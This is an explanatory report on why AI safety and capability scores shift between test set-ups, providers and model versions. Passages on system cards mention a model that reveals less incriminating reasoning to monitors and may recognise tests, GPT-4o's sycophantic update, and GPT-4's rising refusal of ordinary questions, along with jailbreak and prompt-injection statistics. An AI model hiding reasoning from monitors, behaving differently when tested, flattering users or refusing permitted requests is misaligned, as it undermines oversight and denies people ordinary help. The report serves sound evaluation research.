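In 2026, the institutes of Singapore and South Korea went further and built the whole test twice. For *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues wrote 12 office and personal scenarios in which an agent could leak data without being attacked. In one, the agent must send an outside firm a summary of a meeting whose notes include a private remark about suing that firm.

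Both institutes used the same three models, the same judge model and the same criteria, with ten runs per scenario. Each wrote its own software around them. In Singapore's pipeline, a model playing the user talked to the agent directly, while in Korea's the agent had to call a tool to ask the user anything. The pipelines also differed in their limits on run length and in how they simulated services such as email. The share of runs that met every criterion for both correctness and safety was:

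| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's pipeline | Korea's pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six gaps are under 5 percentage points. The sixth, for Model B on Singapore's scenarios, is 23 points, or about 2.6 standard errors if we treat the runs as independent. That is probably not chance, even for the largest of six gaps. The gap comes almost entirely from how often Model B did the job correctly. It handled data safely in 100% of those runs in Singapore's pipeline and 98.3% in Korea's.

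Taken alone, the safety results were fairly consistent between pipelines. The share of fully safe runs differed by at most 7.5 percentage points, which is within the noise for samples of about 60 runs, and Model B was the safest in both pipelines on both sets of scenarios. The models' ranking on correctness was less stable. On Korea's scenarios, Model B met the most correctness criteria in Singapore's pipeline, but Model A did in Korea's.

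Part of the disagreement comes from how the pipelines treated unfinished runs. On Korea's scenarios, Singapore left out 17 runs that had hit its limit, 8 of them by Model C, while Korea left out none. Model C was fully correct in 65.4% of the remaining runs in Singapore's pipeline and 50.0% of runs in Korea's. Counting Model C's 8 excluded runs as failures, without rerunning the model, lowers Singapore's figure to 56.7% and removes more than half of the 15-percentage-point gap.

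Some agents also never reached the step at which they could have leaked anything. For Model C on Korea's scenarios, this left 2.5% of the safety criteria untested in Singapore's pipeline and 19.1% in Korea's. Baek and colleagues leave such criteria out of the safety score and publish their share next to it. Otherwise, agents could look careful simply because they often got stuck in a pipeline.

Baek and colleagues think the variation shows how hard it is to reproduce scores with independently built software. They deliberately kept the pipelines different to find out which conclusions would hold across them. As a result, nobody knows what lowered Model B's correctness by 23 percentage points. The judge is an unlikely cause, since it agreed with people on at least 95% of the criteria in a sample from each pipeline. A sensible next test would be to put Singapore's simulated user into Korea's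 pipeline.

### METR changes its framework

A single organisation can face the same problem when it replaces its software. In January 2026 METR moved its time-horizon tests from Vivaria, its own framework, to UK AISI's Inspect. At the same time it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. A model's new score could therefore differ from its old one because of the new software or the changed tasks.

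METR separated the two with bridging runs. First it ran five models on the old tasks in both frameworks:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | +5% |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min | −7% |

All of these changes are small next to the published intervals, such as 71 to 437 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Inspect. But those intervals mostly reflect which tasks are in the test, and the tasks were the same in both frameworks. METR therefore compared each model's success rates task by task, and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria.

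Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon changed by a larger percentage than o3's, but its success rates did not differ significantly between frameworks. The horizon comes from a curve fitted to successes and failures, and the old test had few long tasks, so a few results can change it a lot. Comparing success rates on shared tasks is a better way to check for a framework effect.

The migration also replaced the scaffold and its prompts. METR suspects that the two OpenAI models performed slightly better with Vivaria's scaffold. These figures therefore reflect the combined effect of changing the software and the scaffold, and a team that moved its old scaffold into Inspect unchanged might see a smaller effect.

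METR next ran three models on the new tasks in both frameworks and found only minor differences. With both sets of runs, o3 has a complete two-by-two table:

| o3 | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 min | 78 min |
| New tasks | 116 min | 119 min |

Changing the tasks first raises o3's horizon by 23%, and changing the framework then raises it by another 3%. Changing the framework first lowers the horizon by 17%, and changing the tasks then raises it by 53%. Some of this difference is noise, but as in the invented company's table, the effect attributed to each change depends on which is made first. METR's conclusion that the framework had a fairly small effect fits o3's results on the new tasks better than those on the old ones.

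The largest changes were in models that METR did not test in both frameworks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and GPT-4 1106's fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to noise. For these two models, that explanation is inferred from the results of other models, but it is plausible. Another GPT-4 version, 0314, provides good evidence for it. Its horizon fell by 35% when METR ran it on the new tasks in the old framework, so Inspect can't have caused the drop.

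### When the old model is gone

METR tested GPT-4 0314 in Vivaria because the model was about to be withdrawn. METR got new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models that had old ones. Some of the rest were no longer available, and others were far behind the best models of their time or too old for the new scaffold. GPT-2's weights are public, for example, but METR would have had to change the tool-calling part of the scaffold to run it. A bridging run therefore needs a saved copy of the weights, but having one is not always enough.

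Comparing one model's old score with another's new score can mislead even when both scores are sound. GPT-5's time horizon was 16 times that of GPT-4 1106 in the old set-up and 59 times in the new one. If GPT-4 1106 had become unavailable before METR could run it again, METR would have had to compare GPT-5's new score with GPT-4 1106's old one, which gives a ratio of 25 that holds in neither set-up. Adjusting the old score by the average change in other models would not help much either, because changes across models ranged from a fall of 57% to a rise of 55%.

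The missing models also make the long-term trend look more stable than it may be. METR reused its old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and found that horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, the same as before. But the two trends share these earliest points, which makes their doubling times more similar. Among models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days in the old measurements to 131 days in the new ones.

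METR's case is a good reason to measure several old models, both weak and strong, on both the old and new set-ups before those models become unavailable. If the tasks and the framework both have to change, evaluators should run at least some models with only one changed. METR did this for several models, but not for GPT-5.

### The computer that runs the test

Two teams can use the same model, tasks and scaffold but give the agent different amounts of memory and processing power. In a coding test, the agent installs packages and runs programs, which crash if they need more memory than the machine allows. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the set-ups with the most and least resources (p < 0.01). That is larger than many of the gaps between adjacent models at the top of a leaderboard.

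Anthropic tried six configurations, from the resources that each task specifies up to no limit, and the score did not rise steadily across them. Tripling the specified resources cut the share of runs with infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score did not change significantly (p = 0.40), presumably because many of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Going from triple resources to no limit lowered the errors by only another 1.6 pp, yet most of the 6 pp gain in score must have come from this change. Most likely, agents with plenty of memory could solve tasks by memory-intensive methods that a tighter limit rules out.

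The fair configuration depends on the purpose of the test. To compare models, it may be enough to give them all the same resources and publish the amount, although a tight limit will favour models that write efficient code. A test of dangerous capabilities should provide ample resources, since an attacker can rent a bigger machine.

The Terminal-Bench team has since adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0 of its test. It runs the tasks with far more resources than they need and then looks for a lower setting that leaves the scores unchanged. It also gives every task an eight-hour time limit, which the best models rarely reach.

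### New versions of a test

Repairing a test can change scores as much as a new model does. The best-documented repairs are to capability tests, but OpenAI, after finding serious faults in SWE-bench Verified, warns that such flaws can also misrepresent safety cases.

When Snorkel AI, a data company that contributed to the repair of 28 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared scores before and after the repair, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had gained the most, 12.1 percentage points. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), the largest gains were on tasks where outside software had changed since the task was written, the machine's resources didn't match the task, or the instructions were faulty. Changes in outside software complicate comparisons over time because they can make a test harder without anybody editing it.

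Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions by what they do to old results, which is more specific than UK AISI's label for changes that break comparability:

| Number that goes up | What has changed | What happens to old results |
|---|---|---|
| First | Tasks, prompts, tools, data or computing resources | Run the agents again |
| Second | The grader | Regrade the saved runs |
| Third | Documentation, or fixing the versions of outside software | Keep them |

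The rule also shows which changes still allow comparisons with a withdrawn model. A new grader can score the model's saved runs, but nobody can run the model on a new task. The third row looks too optimistic in one respect, because if a piece of outside software has already changed, fixing its version today doesn't make last year's runs comparable with new ones.

Version 4.0 also removed eight tasks, which changes the average score even for an agent that behaves exactly as before. Every recent model solved two of these tasks every time, so removing them lowers their scores. Two others were removed because of refusals, which raises the score of any model that had refused them, even though it is no more capable.

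Scores can change even when the tasks, runs and grades stay the same. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the formula that turns its results into time horizons. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length. The old formula included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat, which inflated the horizons of strong models and tended to reduce those of weak ones. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR only had to recalculate from saved results, so it could also correct the scores of withdrawn models.

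In the same analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, although it sometimes failed very short tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours. Perfect results on short tasks make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. It is worth checking that two published horizons came from the same version of the formula before treating the difference as progress.

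## Scores watched over time in deployed services and developers' reports

People who use a hosted model can repeat the same test every month, but the provider may retrain the model, change its servers or edit a hidden system prompt between tests, often without announcing it. If the score changes, users have to infer the cause from the outputs or wait for the provider to explain.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

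*How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known study of this kind. Its models are long outdated, but people still misread score changes in the same ways. The researchers put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, using a temperature of 0.1 and the default system prompt. OpenAI still offered both versions as dated snapshots, so they had more control than outside observers usually do.

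Some headlines took the results to mean that ChatGPT was getting dumber. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study showed a change in behaviour and no loss of capability. Chen and colleagues then revised the paper in October 2023, and the revision makes it possible to check most of the objections. For GPT-4, it gives these results (the last two rows follow from its breakdown of right and wrong answers):

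| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers to 100 sensitive questions | 21% | 5% |
| The same questions inside a jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| Code accepted as written (50 problems) | 52% | 10% |
| Code accepted after removing extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Correct on 500 prime numbers | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Correct on 500 composite numbers | 70.4% | 99.8% |

The apparent collapse in coding came from formatting. The prompt asked for code only, but the June version put formatting marks around its code, and the website that checked the programs rejected them. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the June version passed 70% of the problems, compared with 52% for the March version. That difference is only 9 problems, or about 1.9 standard errors, so it is weak evidence of improvement, and there is no sign of a decline. The format did change, though, and this would have broken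 any software that expected bare code.

In the original mathematics test, models had to identify whether numbers were prime. All the numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task.

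In the revised paper, which added 500 composites, GPT-4's overall accuracy still fell from 84.0% in the March version to 51.1% in the June version. The two tests probably gave different results because they used different composites. Chen and colleagues sampled at random from a range in which about 95% of composites have a factor below 30, while Narayanan and Kapoor left out all such numbers. The March version could apparently recognise many of the easy composites, such as numbers that end in 0 or 5.

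The drop in GPT-4's accuracy between the March and June versions mostly came from a change in how it responded to one instruction. The March version scored 32.9 percentage points higher than the June version when the prompt asked for step-by-step thinking, but only 8.6 points higher when it didn't. The June version did not follow the instruction, and its average reply was 4 characters long. Nobody tested whether it could have solved the problems if a different prompt had made it reason.

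In the same study, GPT-4's score as a research agent rose misleadingly from 1.2% to 37.8%. In March, the agent's scaffold had been unable to read some of GPT-4's answers, including correct ones, because they were in the wrong format. At least part of the gain came because the scaffold could later read more of the model's answers.

The finding on sensitive questions is the best supported as a change in the model, because the questions and settings were the same and people labelled every response by hand. The two versions differed on 16 of the 100 questions, and in all 16 the later version refused where the earlier one had answered. The fall of 47 percentage points under the jailbreak is also far too large to be due to chance.

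Chen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added a stronger "safety layer", and a filter outside the model's weights could also have increased refusals. GPT-4 had also become more reluctant to answer in general. On a survey of ordinary opinion questions, the share it answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. The study therefore supports the claim that the June service refused more, but not that it had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

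### What developers found when users complained

A developer can inspect the systems behind a model's interface. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three bugs in the infrastructure that serves its models on several kinds of hardware. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

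One of the bugs was in the step that picks out the most probable tokens before the software draws one. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault appeared or disappeared with unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic says its evaluations did not reveal the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Averaging can hide such a fault too. Suppose a model has a safe rate of 90%, 16% of requests reach a faulty server, and the fault turns one in ten safe responses unsafe. The overall safe rate falls by only 1.4 percentage points, which a test with 500 items could easily miss.

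Anthropic investigated another wave of complaints in spring 2026. This time, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* found three changes to the product, while the service that developers reach directly through the API (the programming interface) was unaffected. With two well-known cases from other sources, the causes fall into five groups:

| What changed | Case | When |
|---|---|---|
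| Weights | A training update made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic | April 2025 |
| Serving infrastructure | Three bugs degraded Claude's answers | August to September 2025 |
| Default settings | Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April 2026 |
| Product scaffold | Claude Code kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 |
| System prompt | Claude Code limited the length of the model's messages (xAI's Grok had three system-prompt incidents in 2025) | 16 to 20 April 2026 |

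Only the GPT-4o case involved new weights. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) recount in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that OpenAI blamed an update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and withdrew it within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so anyone who had tested it a week earlier couldn't tell whether their results still applied.

The reasoning was deleted because of a change meant to save time. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept clearing reasoning on every later turn, so the model continued without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic's internal tests did not reproduce the problem at first, in part because it occurred only in sessions that had been idle.

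An instruction in the system prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, normally, 100 words in its final response. Anthropic had seen no harm in weeks of internal testing. It later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Removing single lines gives good evidence about cause, but the drop appeared on one of several evaluations and Anthropic gives no margin of error.

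The Claude Code changes affected different users and models at different times, and Anthropic says that together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. An observer could have narrowed down the cause by running the same tests through Claude Code and the API at the same reasoning effort. If scores fell only in Claude Code, the model's weights would be an unlikely cause.

Anthropic's two investigations were about quality, not safety, but the same kinds of changes can affect a safety score. Outsiders have to take much of these accounts on trust. For example, they can't directly check Anthropic's claim that it never intentionally degrades its models.

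### Detecting a changed model from outside

The first thing to check is whether the model was tested under an *alias*, a general name that points to whichever version the provider currently recommends. Many providers offer aliases, and an evaluator who tests the same one twice may have tested two different models. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that "deepseek-chat" stayed available from May 2024 while DeepSeek replaced the model behind it several times, and that Google's automatically updated Gemini aliases always lead to the latest stable model. All nine developers in the paper's sample offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a central list of what each alias currently points to.

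The configuration behind a dated model name can still change. OpenAI used to return an identifier with each response that was meant to represent the configuration of its servers. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt 69,600 times between March and May 2026, divided equally among six OpenAI model names. Even the most stable dated name returned 37 identifiers, the most common of which came with only 18.8% of responses. OpenAI has not publicly documented exactly what the identifier covers, and a new one may only mean that another server with the same weights responded. The identifiers show that the configuration kept changing, but they are weak evidence of whether the model's behaviour changed.

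Statistical tests compare outputs instead. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) collects responses to the same prompts from a trusted copy of a model and from the API, and checks whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. A trusted copy is available for models such as Meta's Llama, whose weights are public. According to *AgentProv* (2026), the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama services as having "silently drifted". That wording slightly overstates the result, because a comparison with the published weights can't show whether a service changed over time or was different from the start.

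*You've Changed* (2025) detects changes to a model by comparing features of the text it generates. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) is designed to catch a dishonest provider that substitutes another model on only some requests, and its test needs a full copy of the original model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that the API reports for a single output token. Fine-tuning or quantisation typically alters all the weights, so even one token's probabilities tend to shift. However, only some APIs report these probabilities.

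Chauvin and colleagues developed B3IT, which checks whether a model has changed without needing token probabilities or a copy of the model. At temperature zero, most prompts always produce the same first token, but some produce either of two tokens that are tied for most probable. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie. B3IT finds prompts with such ties by sending random prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. It records 50 responses to each prompt it keeps. Later checks send five of these prompts three times each and compare the responses with the record.

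The simplest version of the test raises an alarm if a token appears in one set of responses but not in the other. Suppose a prompt had two tied tokens and a changed model now always gives one of them. The test misses this only if all 50 recorded responses were that same token, which has a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰. The main problem is false alarms, because three new responses from an unchanged model will all be the same token a quarter of the time (2 × ½³). B3IT therefore averages the differences over its five prompts.

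Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine small open models they had altered by known amounts. It gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 90% of the time, and 87% of the time after a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The best alternative that also used only output text reached 61% at a similar cost and 88% for $67.

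They also monitored 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in 8. A public changelog confirms one of these changes, in which the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

This sensitivity makes an alarm hard to interpret. A single step of fine-tuning can trigger one but might have no measurable effect on a safety score, and a new server or compiler can also break a tie. An alarm is a reason to repeat the safety test, but it doesn't by itself explain why an earlier score moved.

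The absence of an alarm is more useful for attribution. If a sensitive test finds no change in the service while the safety score falls, the evaluator should first check the items, the grader and the scaffold. But B3IT tests only the start of the response to a very short prompt. It would probably have missed a fault that affected a small share of requests, as well as all three of the Claude Code problems, which did not affect the API. Chauvin and colleagues found no usable prompts for about a fifth of the 131 services they searched.

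*AgentProv* argues that free text is becoming a less reliable signal, because many services now return only an agent's structured actions. A provider that knows the test prompts could also adjust a new model to give the same answers as the old one. Ristea and Mavroudis think secure hardware could provide a technical guarantee by signing each response together with a record of the exact configuration, but this would require the provider's cooperation and new infrastructure.

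### New models next to old ones in system cards

Developers publish comparisons between model versions in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model did better than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on an automated behavioural audit, in which one model probes another in many staged situations. The ranking supports a claim about the models only if all four faced the same auditing model and the same judge. Anthropic also reports a slight regression on the audit in the card for the later Mythos 5.1.

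The two cards also show how a change in a test can make a trend harder to interpret. Both report how well a *helpful-only* version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse, could run an online influence campaign. In what its card calls an "updated" evaluation, Opus 5 remained well below the capability needed to do this alone. Mythos 5.1 scored within the range of one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed that result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated targets. Readers can safely infer a jump in capability from the two results only if both models took the same version of the test.

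A developer may also repair a safety problem outside the model. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 reports some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and says changes to the claude.ai system prompt largely dealt with them. A tester who used claude.ai before and after those changes could have measured an improvement even though the weights were the same. A tester using the API with a different system prompt might still have seen the regressions.

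OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that its scores can't simply be compared with those in earlier cards because policies, graders, datasets and other details of measurement change over time. Its tables place Astra next to earlier models, but the scores for those models come from their latest versions. The column for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, may therefore describe a later version than the one OpenAI launched under that name. This makes the comparison better suited to helping a customer decide whether to switch today than to measuring progress between the two launches.

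The card's table of fixed jailbreak prompts gives the share of attacks that Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking refused, with 95% intervals. All three faced the same prompts, and OpenAI switched off its external safeguards, so the scores should mostly depend on the models. Astra refused a larger share than either of the others.

However, OpenAI's choice of prompts favours the newer model, because attacking models wrote them to get past earlier GPT models. Suppose an old and a new model are equally safe, and each fails on 100 of 1,000 possible attacks, with 40 failures in common. If the test consists of the 100 attacks that beat the old model, the old model scores 0% and the new one 60%. A test built from the new model's failures would reverse the scores. The same problem affects the card's main set of harmful conversations, which OpenAI built around cases that its existing models handled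 badly.

OpenAI acknowledges that low scores for the earlier models are expected. It also took half the jailbreak prompts from an attacker that was not used to generate Astra's training data. This is a good check on whether Astra had merely learned to resist one attacker's style, but Astra still has an advantage because OpenAI directed its attackers at the earlier models.

Astra also did better than the earlier models in another test in the card, and this result is better evidence that Astra itself is more robust. The attackers in this test conversed with each model and adjusted their strategy to its answers, so each model faced attacks aimed at its own weaknesses. These attackers were also quite different from the ones used in training.

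On prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page to redirect an agent, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. This gain of 3.6 pp means that attack success fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once 98% of the time at the old rate and 19% at the new one. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker of the same family as the one in this test, so the gain may be smaller against other attacks.

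OpenAI also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks taken from its own staff's use, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Using real tasks avoids the problem of prompts chosen to defeat the old model. But the card says that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. If the monitor relied on that reasoning, it may have caught a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour, which would lower the flag count even if the behaviour stayed the same.

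Astra may also have behaved well because it recognised the tests. Apollo Research, a safety lab that examined the model, found more evaluation awareness than before. The news site Transformer reports that Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

OpenAI changed some of Astra's scores after publishing them. On 22 September 2026, nearly three weeks after release, the company revised Astra's results on a health test because it had configured the test wrongly. It also updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions, so that later models' scores can be related to the old ones. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also raised some of the scores published in its launch announcement, and that each score there is the highest at any level of reasoning effort. Scores for different models may therefore come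 from different settings.

Even a sound table covers only the models the developer tested. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers in their sample published safety comparisons between versions. They scored OpenAI 23 out of 37 for disclosing changes after release, Anthropic 20 and Google 18. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model now answering requests is the one in the published evaluation.

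## What evaluators disclose and what standards ask of them

Most readers of a safety score can't rerun the test, so they can attribute a change in the score only if the evaluator published enough about both the old test and the new one. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe trying to choose between two reports whose scores for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified were about ten points apart. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they knew the scaffolds differed but still couldn't tell which score to cite. One score came from the official scaffold, which its maintainers had since relabelled, so even the version was hard to establish.

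### How much evaluators disclose

Three surveys from 2026 give a rough idea of how common such gaps are. Reuel, Chim and colleagues gathered about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models in *Evaluation Cards* (2026). *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) covers research papers that apply language models to software engineering, and its percentages are consistent with a sample of 286 papers. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi read the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks, eight of them for agents.

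| Detail | Share that disclosed it | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | 16% | 286 software-engineering papers |
| Full wording of the prompts | 70% | The same papers |
| Temperature | 6% | 50,461 benchmark results |
| Maximum output length | 4% | The same results |
| Plan and limits of the evaluation | 0% | The agent results among them |
| Scaffold, tools and environment in full | 0 of 8 | Papers that introduced agent benchmarks |
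| Sampling method and number of attempts | 2 of 8 | The same papers |
| Cost of running the models | 0 of 8 | The same papers |

The software-engineering papers were about four times as likely to print their prompts in full as to name the exact model version. Readers could often rerun the prompts without knowing which version had produced the original answers.

Reuel and colleagues set a low bar for reproducibility. An ordinary result needed only a stated temperature and output limit, and an agent's result also needed the scaffold, a plan of the evaluation and its limits, but 96.5% of results lacked at least one of these. Evaluators probably disclose somewhat more than this figure suggests, because the database takes many results from leaderboards and converted files, and an empty field may mean that the evaluator stated the setting somewhere else.

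Developers disclosed less than outsiders. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both, the developers' records contained an average of 0.0% of the basic fields, compared with 16.6% for the outsiders' records. For 98.2% of the pairs in the database, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences will be due to chance, because the 5% threshold does not account for sample size.

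Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored each paper from 0 to 1 on five kinds of information: the identity of the benchmark and its grader, the scaffold, the sampling settings, the cost and a breakdown of failures. The agent papers averaged 0.38, against 0.66 for the other four, because they disclosed less about cost, failures and the version of the benchmark. The scaffold field, which applies only to agent papers, raises their average slightly, from 0.36, although the audit suggests that the field lowers it. One person did all the scoring, and later reports that use these benchmarks may disclose more than the papers that introduced them.

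None of the eight agent papers specified exactly which test environment it used. An environment often comes as a *container image*, a packaged copy of the test's software, and several papers identified theirs by a tag such as "latest". The maintainer can later attach the same tag to a different image. A *digest*, an identifier computed from the image's contents, changes whenever they do, so publishing it would show whether two tests used the same environment.

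Evaluators also rarely publish how much a score depends on their own choices. Messing reviewed ten benchmarks and found none that separated the variation due to prompts or temperature.

### What the standards require

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the most concrete guidance. It asks evaluators to record "the model version, provider, code commit hash, and all relevant protocol settings". (A commit hash identifies one exact state of the code.) It also asks them to keep full logs of the tested model and any judge model.

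For comparisons, the Network says the grader and scoring criteria should always be the same, but prompts and sampling settings may differ between models if the aim is to find out the most each can do. Under this rule, the company with the bank email would have to regrade its spring responses with the new judge before publishing 92% and 85% side by side.

This guidance is narrow for safety purposes because it mostly concerns capability tests and leaves out refusal tests, agent tests and evaluations of propensity. The Network expects many of the practices to apply to agents as well. For the rest, it refers evaluators to other documents, including an example protocol from METR and the paper *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*.

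It also refers them to AI 800-2, NIST's guidance on automated benchmark tests, which covers agents as well as plain models. The wording is mild: evaluators should "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", and releasing transcripts counts only as an emerging practice, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Other practices in the draft include documenting the test's settings and qualifying the claims evaluators make from it. The draft also includes a warning that a statistical analysis may not account for the prompt format or the conditions in the test environment.

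The Princeton researchers want the final version to go further. In their own study of 14 models, they ran every task five times, and they recommend publishing how much each task's outcome varies between runs. They also argue that nobody can assess an agent's safety properly without transcripts. On a customer-service test, they had a judge model check the transcripts against a list of rules. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which accuracy scores alone would not have revealed.

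The companion document, AI 800-3, covers statistics. NIST's *New Report* explains that evaluators often publish one accuracy figure without making clear which of two things it measures. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the particular items in the test. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the larger population of similar items, and it needs a wider interval. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company may therefore have good evidence that its new model is worse on the 500 requests in its test, but much weaker evidence that it is worse on similar requests. NIST recommends that evaluators adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. An interval for either kind of accuracy can still leave out variation between scaffolds, because both kinds concern the choice of items.

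The EU's code has more force. Developers can choose whether to sign it, but those that do commit to its requirements, and the AI Act behind it is law. Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security Chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the Network notes. *Internal validity* roughly means that a result reflects what the evaluator set out to measure and not a fault in the test. A developer that changed its template, tools and grader between releases and kept no record would struggle to show that the difference between its two scores is internally valid.

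For chemical and biological tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out what developers should include in their model reports. One criterion reads "Clearly state the number of unique questions/items models were evaluated against", and if those items are a subset, the developer should also give the size of the original test. This matters because evaluators sometimes run only part of an expensive benchmark without mentioning it. Other criteria cover answer formats, scoring details and the number of human graders, and developers that altered an outside test in a way that affects grading have extra questions to answer. Readers comparing two such reports could tell that a test had shrunk without having to see any of its hazardous questions.

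Shared file formats may help people compare scores more than reporting rules do. Every Eval Ever, an open format launched in February 2026, has fields for the temperature, output limit, prompt template and the evaluator's relationship to the developer. Software converts existing files from Inspect and two other frameworks, so evaluators don't have to fill in a form. Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards on top of these records. The cards flag pairs of scores that diverge and list the settings that differ, but they can't show which settings caused the gap.

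None of these documents forces an evaluator to publish anything:

| Document | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Initial public draft, January 2026; comments closed on 31 March | Nobody |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Published February 2026 | Nobody |
| The Network's guide | Completed July 2026 | Nobody |
| EU code, Safety and Security Chapter | Published | Developers that choose to sign |
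| STREAM | Published August 2025 | Nobody |
| Every Eval Ever | Open format, launched February 2026 | Nobody |

AI 800-2 was still a draft when the Network's guide linked to it in July. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) followed in November, also as a draft, with comments open until 22 February. In a separate draft on AI documentation, NIST explains that requirements worded with "shall" apply only to people who adopt the document voluntarily and claim to conform to it.

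### What each proposal would add

Zhang and colleagues propose a disclosure standard for scaffolds, and consider leaderboard comparisons of agents on long tasks incomplete without one. Disclosure takes little effort and would have answered some of Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's questions about the two SWE-bench reports. But even with a perfect description of two scaffolds, readers can't tell whether a lower score with the second comes from the model.

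Publishing item-level results next to the total lets readers make a paired comparison and check whether the items that changed have something in common, such as a very long answer. Evaluators could also run the same items in two answer formats, such as multiple choice and free text. A drop in score that appears in both formats is less likely to be an artefact of either.

Zhang and colleagues go further still and want evaluators to test a matrix of models and set-ups, then report how much each contributes to the variance in scores. This is the only proposal here that measures the interaction between model and set-up. It also costs the most, and readers who want a ranking may average the matrix into one number.

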